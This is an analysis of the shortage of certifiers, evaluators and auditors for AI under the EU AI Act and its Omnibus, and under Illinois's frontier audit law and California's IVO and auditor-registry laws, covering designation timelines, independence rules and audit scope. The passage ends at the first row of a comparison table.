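Member states had until August 2, 2025 to designate a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. As of June 17, 2026, only nine of the 27 had designated both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks.

| Position in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
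| Draft law, announcement or one authority | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority designated | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

None of the 12 countries in the middle row had formally designated a notifying authority. Spain, for example, had a market surveillance authority but had only proposed a notifying authority, and Portugal had not even identified one. That left two-thirds of the member states with no AI authority to which a certifier could apply.

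A provider may choose any notified body in the EU, so not every country needs one. But the missing countries included Germany, France and the Netherlands, where many established certifiers are based. Germany's upper house of parliament has since cleared the country's implementing law, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies.

There is no reliable public count of the certifiers designated under the AI Act, but the total was probably zero or close to it in mid-2026. After negotiators agreed on the Omnibus that May, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, responded that designation could begin only once the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. It complained that almost two years had passed "largely unused". Team-NB speaks only for medical-device certifiers,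 so one of the nine countries with both authorities could have designated a body in another field sooner.

Certifiers of biometric systems have the least time, because the duties for those systems start in December 2027, eight months before the duties for AI in products. If designation begins in early 2027, the first certifiers will have less than a year to get approved, hire staff and assess their first systems.

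### What happened with medical devices

The EU has introduced a certification duty without enough certifiers before. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation required notified bodies to reapply for designation under stricter rules, and manufacturers to obtain new certificates for devices already on sale. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic, about 20 notified bodies were ready.

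By October 2022, notified bodies had received more than 8,000 applications and issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Many older certificates were due to expire in May 2024, which could have forced manufacturers to stop selling devices that hospitals relied on. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The extension let manufacturers keep selling their devices, but patients had to wait longer for the stricter checks.

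Certifiers were also concentrated in a few countries. Medtech Insight's *Total Number Of IVD Regulation Designations Reaches 10* listed ten notified bodies under the parallel regulation for in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), with four in Germany and two in the Netherlands. If AI certifiers follow the same pattern, a delay in one or two countries could hold up much of the European supply.

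The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. This should make it easier to introduce, because certifiers won't have to reassess every existing product at once. However, the exemption gives companies a reason to launch systems before the duties begin and to avoid major changes afterwards. Certifiers also have to learn a new subject while most of its standards are missing.

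In October 2025, Team-NB warned the European Commission that another shortage of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the AI Act and delay new products, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. It expected unclear rules to produce incomplete applications, which take certifiers longer to process. It also asked for help with the cost of hiring specialists, so its members would gain if the Commission took the warning seriously. But they went through the medical-device shortage themselves, and the Commission largely agreed about the cause. When it proposed the Omnibus a month later, it listed delays in designating authorities and certifiers among the problems that could jeopardise the Act's start.

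The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, deals with the risk more directly. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IV*, it requires member states to strive for, but not guarantee, a sufficient number of notified bodies by December 11, 2026. Efforts to meet that goal may make certification under the AI Act harder, because notified bodies under both laws will need cybersecurity specialists.

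### How the Omnibus helps existing certifiers

The Omnibus makes designation easier for bodies that already certify products such as medical devices or lifts. Where a product law provides for it, a certifier can use a single application and assessment for both that law and the AI Act. It can reuse documents from its existing designation, and if it is designated under several product laws, it has to apply only once.

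Another change partly makes up for the missing national authorities. The authority that already supervises certifiers under a product law will also handle these joint applications, unless the member state chooses another. A medical-device certifier in a country without an AI authority may therefore still have somewhere to apply, but the change doesn't help a company that certifies only biometric systems.

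Existing product certifiers can also assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act, but only if their current designation included a check of their independence and AI expertise. They must apply for designation under the Act by January 28, 2028. The Omnibus is unclear about when this temporary power ends. According to its preamble, the power lasts 18 months from July 27, 2026, which would end it about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. Article 43 sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. If the preamble's end date applies, a certifier whose application is still pending in August 2028 would have to turn clients away just as they need certificates.

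These changes usefully remove duplicate paperwork, but they don't increase the number of people trained to assess AI. Team-NB still expects bottlenecks and thinks many medical-device certifiers may have to go through a completely new designation. The European Commission has promised guidelines on the competence certifiers need and on how to designate them, which could at least keep the 27 member states from interpreting "requisite competence" differently.

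### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

No notified body certifies general-purpose AI models, even the most capable ones. The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means.

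Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate information security. Developers have to give them enough access, information and time. The evaluators look for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, but the Code doesn't ask them to judge whether the developer complied with the AI Act, so their work is an evaluation rather than an audit.

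The Code allows two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks have already been assessed and accepted. It can also proceed without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. It also has to justify the absence of outside evaluators in its model report to the AI Office.

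The second exception lets a frontier developer that can't find an evaluator release its model anyway, provided that it judges the risks acceptable. Under Article 43, by contrast, a company that needs a notified body for a new face-recognition system can't sell the system if it can't find one.

A good argument for the exception is that only a few organisations can test frontier models for risks such as their usefulness in making biological weapons. Without it, a fully booked evaluator could delay a release for months, and developers might hire less competent evaluators just to meet the requirement. Under the Code, the absence of an outside test is also a reason for caution, so a developer can't assume that an untested model is safe.

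But the Code doesn't specify how much more cautious the developer should be. The developer also decides whether candidates are qualified and what terms to offer them. If it offers too little money or time, its search may fail even when qualified evaluators are available. The exception also gives developers little reason to book evaluators in advance or help new ones get started. The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking who applied, what the developer offered and why it rejected the applicants. It could also test the model itself, if it has enough staff.

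### The AI Office's own capacity

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them. Developers that don't comply risk fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Unlike a private evaluator, it doesn't need the developer's consent to begin an assessment.

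The AI Office had 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A team that size could examine a few models closely but could hardly repeat every developer's safety tests for every major release. The Office will have to rely on developers' own reports for much of its evidence and choose carefully which ones to check.

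Outside experts can add to this capacity. In June 2026 the EU appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). The panel can alert the AI Office to models that may pose systemic risks and advise it on how to evaluate them. As advisers, its members can't replace full-time investigators, though the Office may appoint some of them to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

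The AI Office can also pay contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. However, the Office will need many of the same evaluators that developers are supposed to appoint under the Code. An evaluator that tests a model for its developer can't credibly check the same model for the regulator, so hiring by both will leave each with fewer evaluators to choose from in an already small pool.

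The Omnibus has also made the AI Office responsible for supervising many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also appoint outside auditors and recover its costs from companies that broke the rules. If one of these systems needs third-party certification before sale, the Office is responsible for the assessment. It must delegate the work to a notified body, however, so it will face the same shortage of certifiers.

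The preamble to the Omnibus makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for assessing AI in the largest platforms and search engines, a group that now includes ChatGPT. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act, but it will start from reports by auditors who have often avoided judging algorithms or setting their own risk thresholds.

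The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. It doesn't specify how many staff and leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process. By October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace of enforcement and the resources devoted to it, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

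## Illinois: the first American mandate to audit frontier developers

Illinois has gone further than the EU on frontier models by requiring outside audits, but it has no equivalent of the EU's notifying authorities to approve the auditors. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of it (Schweikert 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*).

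### Who needs an audit and when

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one needs an audit only if it is a large frontier developer, meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a small AI lab that belongs to a large group can qualify.

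Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups, told senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts nearly all such companies for now. Kudon replied that this is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, but a company that has that much revenue can afford a lawyer.

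The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Act doesn't specify which period the audit covers or when the auditor has to finish. Developers already publish frameworks under California's law, but Illinois doesn't require them to follow one until the day the audit duty starts. An auditor who started work that January would have only a few weeks of compliance to examine, so the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

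The number of developers that need an audit should become clear sooner. From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act and must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

### What the auditor has to examine

Law firms disagree about how much of the Act the audit covers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the whole Act, as do Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with only the section on frontier AI frameworks.

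DLA Piper's reading fits the text best. The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. The same subsection uses "this Act" when it refers to the whole law, so the narrower wording is unlikely to be a mistake. But Section 10 contains several duties besides the framework.

| Duty of a large frontier developer | Section | Covered by the audit |
|---|---|---|
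| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year | 10(a)–(b) | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | 10(c) | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | 10(e) | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 10(f) | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | 15 | No |
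| File a disclosure statement and pay fees | 18 | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | 20 | No |

One provision supports the wider reading. Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own Act if the standard meets four conditions. One condition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is that the standard requires audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's. The Act specifies that the federal audits must cover incident reporting, which would be odd if legislators thought their own audits left it out. This can't override the plain wording of Section 10, but it shows that the drafting wasn't fully consistent.

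The auditor may still examine some incident reports. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow its framework. If a developer commits in its framework to report incidents to the state within 72 hours, a late report falls within the audit. Retaliation against a whistleblower would normally not be covered. Developers that take a wider view of the audit's scope can ask their auditors to check compliance with the whole Act.

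Section 10 doesn't require auditors to test models. The developer has to explain in its framework how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the auditor checks that it carried out the review. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", which could suggest that auditors must test the models themselves.

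The ban on misleading statements may lead auditors to examine the models more closely. If a developer announces that its safeguards block almost every request for help with biological weapons, the auditor has to check whether the developer's evidence supports this claim. However, the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to carry out its duties and given them enough authority. Latham & Watkins suggests a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and written procedures for escalating incidents. An auditor could ask whether the safety officer can stop a release over the product team's objections, and look for a case where this happened.

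### Access, publication and penalties

The auditor's right of access includes unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer may make auditors read materials on its premises, without taking notes or keeping copies. This protects secrets, although auditors normally keep working papers so that another auditor can retrace their reasoning. Under the strictest restrictions, a reviewer would need the developer's cooperation to see the evidence again. The developer must keep the full audit report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, but the Act has no rule on keeping the underlying test logs.

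The auditor must judge whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10, explain any material deviations and recommend how to improve compliance. The report must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. These details should help readers distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one. But the Act doesn't set a level of assurance, whereas the EU requires reasonable assurance from auditors of online platforms. An Illinois auditor could apparently offer only limited assurance, or use one of the AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier audits.

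Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

The state isn't guaranteed to see more of the report than the public. The agency and the Attorney General can ask for access, but the developer can give them the same redacted version. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to read the full report. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to receive some. The Attorney General could seek the full report in a lawsuit, but may need to read it first to know whether a lawsuit is justified.

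Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties in court. The first time a developer skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and each later violation can cost it as much as $3 million. The maximum first penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a negligible share for the largest developers. The Act contains no penalty for careless auditors. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, which may worry them more than the penalties.

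### Senator Curran's neighbour

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, replaced the bill's entire text. The new text required auditors to follow "best practices" but set no qualifications for them. Two days later John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in it to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor".

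A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, addressed much of this objection. It required "generally accepted auditing standards" and "demonstrated competence", and banned both financial interests between auditor and developer and fees that depend on the audit's result. It also postponed the first audits from 2027 to 2028. According to Schweikert, the amendments drew on requests from the emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. Curran later became a chief co-sponsor of the bill.

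The same amendment weakened the reporting requirements. The May 11 text would have required auditors to list every instance of non-compliance they identified, but they now have to describe only material deviations. The earlier text also let developers redact the copy available to the state only where federal law required it.

The new wording would probably rule out Curran's neighbour, but it is still vague. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for auditing financial statements set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An AI safety audit has no financial statements to examine, so the phrase needs a broader meaning here.

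The closest American fit is the AICPA's separate attestation standards, which cover opinions on other subjects, including whether an organisation complied with a law. Accountants already use them for SOC 2 reports, which assess how well a company protects its customers' data. ISAE 3000, which Brown recommends for AI audits, is the international counterpart. The US Government Accountability Office wrote its auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, for public bodies and programmes, but their rules on performance audits could be adapted to a developer's safety procedures.

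The choice of standard affects who can do the audits. State laws generally reserve reports under the AICPA's attestation standards for licensed accounting firms, while ISAE 3000 is open to other practitioners who meet comparable rules on ethics and quality. If a court read the Illinois law as requiring the AICPA's standards, most specialist AI evaluators could not sign an audit on their own.

The Act does not assign any agency to define the phrase. The state's first report on the Act, which may recommend changes to it, is due by January 1, 2029, a year after the audit duty begins. Until then, developers and their auditors will have to choose a standard and defend it.

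Auditors have standards for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting a conclusion, but they lack agreed criteria for frontier safety, such as how to tell whether a biological-weapons test was good enough. The American Innovators Network, quoted in SCETV's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Legislation on AI Regulation, Insurance Rates*, was therefore half right when it complained that the audits rely on "auditing standards that do not yet exist".

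"Demonstrated competence" includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An auditor can therefore use contractors for this expertise, and the person who signs the report doesn't have to be an expert in frontier model safety. The developer decides whether a candidate is competent.

The ban on financial interests would stop an auditor and a developer from owning shares in each other. It applies to the auditing organisation, while the report only has to disclose the conflicts of individual staff. On its own, the Act might let a former employee who still owns shares in a developer help to audit it. Accountants' professional independence rules are stricter, which is another reason the choice of standard matters.

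The Act also doesn't expressly stop auditors from selling other services to the developer. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months. In Illinois, a firm could help write a developer's framework in 2027 and audit it in 2028, unless the firm's professional standards forbade this. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. This would give both sides useful practice, but a firm that recommended changes after the trial would be judging its own advice if it also did the later audit.

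### Who could do the audits

Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said that boutique firms and international accounting firms could do the audits (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Scott Wisor of Secure AI expected developers to turn to the Big Four accounting firms and named specialist evaluators such as METR and Transluce as an alternative, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Latham & Watkins, however, advises developers to start looking early because few auditors will probably meet the requirements at first.

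Accounting firms have the strongest claim to the audit work. They have established methods, internal reviewers and systems for checking their own independence, and they supplied most of the first audits under the Digital Services Act within about a year. Malackowski and Malackowski expect them to have little trouble hiring AI specialists, but more trouble fitting the specialists' knowledge into an audit. An accountant can confirm that a safety test took place and found nothing dangerous. But if the testers barely tried to get a dangerous answer out of the model, a specialist has to notice, and the lead auditor has to understand why this undermines the result. Commercial ties could also disqualify some firms. A firm that earns commission on a developer's products, for example, arguably has a financial interest in the developer.

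Specialist evaluators would notice a poor test more easily, and some already know the developers' models well. Apart from inexperience in auditing compliance, their main obstacle is their relationship with the developers. Writing a paper with a developer's staff probably doesn't create a financial interest that the Act forbids, but a large research grant might. Even a permitted tie can discourage criticism, because an evaluator whose research depends on early access to models could lose that access.

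Evaluators may also end up checking their own work. The Act requires each framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If an evaluator tests a model before release and then becomes the developer's auditor, it must judge whether its own test met the framework's requirements. Developers will need different evaluators for testing and auditing, and few organisations can do either for frontier models.

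Certification bodies are used to checking other organisations against written requirements. Accreditation bodies can supervise them, and ISO/IEC 42006 already sets rules for certifiers' competence in AI. But they usually certify companies against a common standard, while an Illinois auditor has to write a reasoned report on each developer's own framework. Accreditation to certify AI management systems wouldn't show that a certifier can assess tests for biological or cyber risks. Malackowski and Malackowski rule out standards bodies because they supply methods and don't sign audits. That objection doesn't apply to certification bodies, including BSI, which is also a standards body.

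A new firm could hire accountants and evaluators from the start and avoid older commercial ties. But it would have no track record, and with so few developers to audit, it might depend on one client for most of its income. Its investors might also own shares in the developers, which the Act doesn't clearly prohibit. Malackowski and Malackowski, who say the profession "does not exist", co-founded one such company, AIQA Global.

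A joint team is probably the most practical arrangement for the first audits, with an accounting firm signing the report and evaluators who have no stake in the developer examining the technical evidence. The Act allows this, since auditors may contract with experts. It would work only if the evaluators could put their disagreements on record. Otherwise, the accounting firm could overrule them on a subject it understands less well.

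### Auditing two promises

The amendments didn't satisfy TechNet, a trade association for technology companies. Its representative Ninia Linero told a Senate committee on May 20 that auditors would still have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. How subjective those determinations are depends largely on what the developer has promised.

A developer might promise in its framework to finish a biological-weapons assessment before deploying any new frontier model, and to keep catastrophic risk at an "acceptable" level.

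To check the first promise, the auditor must determine when the developer deployed each model. Under the Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. A limited release to business customers can therefore count as deployment, even if the public launch comes later. The auditor would use computing records to look for models missing from the developer's list, find the first customer access in the server logs, and compare that date with the date of the final test results. The auditor would also check that the developer tested the version it released, because further training can change what a model can do.

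Suppose the developer deployed six models that year and finished five of the assessments on time. Customers began using the sixth model on March 3, but its last biology test ended on March 10. Two competent auditors should find the same one-week gap, though they might disagree about whether it was material. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer had not substantially complied if the late test revealed a dangerous capability, or that it had if the test found nothing and only a few customers had access. The report might not mention the gap, because the Act requires it to describe only material deviations.

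For the second promise, the auditor would look for a definition of "acceptable" in the framework and the developer's internal policies. The auditor would also ask who judged the risk acceptable, what evidence they saw and whether any staff objected. The Act requires frameworks to describe how developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the auditor can check whether a model crossed one and whether the developer then applied the safeguards it promised. But the Act doesn't limit how much risk may remain with those safeguards in place.

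If the developer never defined "acceptable", the auditor can still report that a senior executive reviewed the evidence and approved the release, but that is only a conclusion about procedure. The auditor would have to rely on personal opinion to conclude that the risk was acceptable, and another auditor could disagree. It would be more honest to conclude that the promise is too vague to audit.

The developer could make the second promise checkable by adding a number. It might promise not to deploy a model that crosses its biological threshold unless the safeguards stop at least 99 percent of attacks in a specified test. In a test of 2,000 attacks, the model passes if no more than 20 succeed. The auditor can check the count, inspect the attacks and perhaps rerun some of them.

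Linero's objection is therefore strong when a framework relies on words like "acceptable" and much weaker when it contains dates and numbers. Didech's reply that suitable firms exist doesn't fully answer this objection, because a qualified auditor still needs something to measure against. Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, said that the audits are meant to ensure compliance. This narrows the auditors' task, since they don't have to decide how safe a model should be. But they still have to decide what counts as "material" and "substantially complied", and the Act defines neither term.

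### Full compliance with a weak framework

The developer also decides how strict its targets are. If it promised to stop only 50 percent of attacks in the same test, 1,000 of the 2,000 could succeed and the auditor would still have to find that it had kept its promise. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, so a developer can't leave out cybersecurity or the risks of using its models internally. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each subject, and the Act sets no minimum standard for those approaches.

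The Act calls for auditors to recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but not to say whether the developer's framework is strong enough, so they have no clear way to object to a weak one. In the EU, an auditor of an online platform can conclude "positive with comments" when the platform's own benchmark is too lax. An Illinois auditor could add similar comments, but the developer chooses the auditor and may prefer one who doesn't.

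The penalties can also encourage vague promises. A developer that promises to stop 99 percent of attacks but stops 98 percent breaks its framework and risks a fine and a public finding, while one that promises "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to catch. The Act therefore gives developers little reason to publish concrete frameworks backed by internal processes that an auditor can verify, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the audits can fulfil their purpose only if developers do so.

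Developers can also change their promises, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. A developer could loosen its framework, release a model under the new version and tell the public several weeks later. It is unclear whether the auditor should then apply the published version or the new one. A careful auditor would report the dates of the change and its publication so readers can see the order of events.

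Illinois had a practical reason not to set safety thresholds itself. The NYU Stern Center notes that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, so a fixed number could soon have proved too strict, too lenient or irrelevant. Checking developers against their own promises also requires fewer new methods, which makes a 2028 start more realistic. The Act relies on publicity to raise the standard. If one developer promises in its framework to stop 99 percent of attacks and another only 50 percent, customers, journalists and legislators can ask why. This comparison is possible only if both developers publish a number and use comparable tests.

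## California: registering auditors before requiring audits

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO or a registered auditor. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits from 2028 but has no one to approve auditors.

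### The audit clauses that didn't survive

Californian legislators had already tried several times to require audits directly. SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, would have required audits, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

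SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed a year later. An Assembly committee added a third-party audit requirement to the bill in July 2025 and approved it nine to none, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols, and the Attorney General would have received the results. The bill became law that autumn without the audit requirement.

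*SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1, 2026 hearing, lists other cases. SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, lost its audit clause before Newsom signed it. AB 1064 would have kept chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm away from children, and an early version required regular independent audits. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. At the time of the hearing, California had not enacted any bill requiring independent audits of AI.

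The committee looked for an explanation in a letter from four trade associations, who called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The associations wanted auditors to have certified credentials, face consequences for misconduct and work to clear standards. The committee inferred that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may audit and how, rather than a lack of interest. This reading is generous, because the associations were writing to oppose AB 1405, which was meant to supply some of those rules. Still, their objection gave legislators a reason to deal with auditors separately.

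### What counts as a covered audit

Both laws apply to a "covered AI audit", which they define as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, an outside auditor who checks whether it ran the tests before each release is doing a covered audit. A lab that only tests the model's knowledge of virology is doing an evaluation, which probably falls outside the definition. A lab that attacks the model's safeguards is harder to classify, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests is arguably a "system" the developer needs to keep its promise.

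The 2025 version of AB 1405 covered only audits required by California statute, and the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the state required none. The enacted version drops this condition, so from 2029 a developer that voluntarily commissions an audit of its compliance with SB 53 will need a registered auditor, even if California never requires an audit.

AB 1405 bans any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit, but only auditors who assess AI on someone else's behalf can register. Read literally, this would stop a developer's own audit department from checking whether the developer complies with the law, a result that legislators are unlikely to have intended. The agency in charge could clarify this in regulations.

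### How the state will designate IVOs

SB 813 makes the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, responsible for designating IVOs. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to decide by January 1, 2028, what applicants must submit, how it will judge them, and how it can suspend or remove those it designates. The law sets no date for the first designations, so there may still be no IVOs by then.

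An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.

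The state won't write the standards itself. In the version of the bill that the Assembly committee analysed in July, a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission would have written two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would have set out how to tell whether an AI system met state law, and an advanced safety standard would have set out how to tell whether it went substantially beyond the law. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standard. Legislators removed the commission and both tiers on August 24, two weeks before the bill became law.

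The agency now has to identify and consider existing standards, with help from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO uses its own methods, so two IVOs could test the same model with different benchmarks, reach different conclusions and both be in good standing. The agency will at least be able to compare their methods, because every IVO must send an annual summary of its standards and methods to the agency and the Legislature. The first summary isn't due until at least a year after designation, and the IVO may redact it to protect trade secrets or security.

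It isn't obvious why a developer would hire an IVO. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework, and the law doesn't reserve any kind of audit for IVOs. IVOs don't have to audit legal compliance, although the law defines them as auditors that do. The benefits to the developer are reputation and some protection in court. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

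The original bill offered much more. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have created high demand for certificates without a mandate, but also given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

### What the registry demands

AB 1405 is the stricter law because it makes registration mandatory for auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit unless they are registered with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

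Registration mostly requires disclosure. Auditors list the California laws they audit under and any certifications they hold, and describe their services in up to 500 words. They also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards they apply and explains the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or reliable. They can redact trade secrets from it. There is no exam or minimum experience requirement, so registration will show only that an auditor has submitted the required information. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

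| | Designation as an IVO (SB 813) | Registration (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to do covered audits | No | Yes, from January 1, 2029 |
| Check before entry | Agency judges the applicant against its published criteria | Auditor supplies the required information |
| Grounds for removal | Ignoring standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, or conduct that casts doubt on integrity or competence | Any violation of AB 1405, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest removal |

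The demanding rules apply once an auditor starts work. The audit team must together have the skills the job requires. The audit must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but most of the standards needed for frontier safety don't exist yet. The report must explain the results and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for each deficiency. It must also disclose what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. This is useful because omitting such gaps can make a superficial audit look thorough. But the auditor delivers the report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it.

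The independence rules in California's AB 1405 fill several gaps in the Illinois Act. Illinois forbids a financial interest between auditor and developer, while AB 1405 forbids any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. This could include a large research partnership. Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, including safety procedures they helped write. A developer's former employee must wait 12 months before auditing anything they were responsible for there.

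The 2025 version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The enacted law only bars them from seeking or negotiating for one during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. AI developers compete with audit firms for the same specialists and can usually pay more, so the prospect of a job could influence an auditor as much as the audit fee.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards, including the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency finds that an accounting firm in good standing has broken the law, it must refer the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. This avoids duplicate rules for firms that already have a regulator, but a board that licenses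 accountants is not well placed to judge whether an auditor should have noticed a poorly designed biological-weapons test.

The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, but it doesn't have to inspect audits routinely. A violation can lead to removal and referral to the Attorney General. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring tools, and it received hardly any. California's system should do somewhat better because it protects employees of audit firms who report misconduct, and they know far more about an audit than a job applicant knows about hiring software. But few outsiders will be able to complain, because they won't see the audit reports.

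The registry could also be short of money. The agency can charge auditors annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running it. If that cost were $500,000 and 20 auditors registered, each would have to pay $25,000 to cover it in full. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it would be a significant expense for a small evaluator.

### The gap before the registry opens

Illinois's audit duty begins on the day that California's criteria for IVOs are due, and a year before California's registry has to open.

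| Date | Illinois | California |
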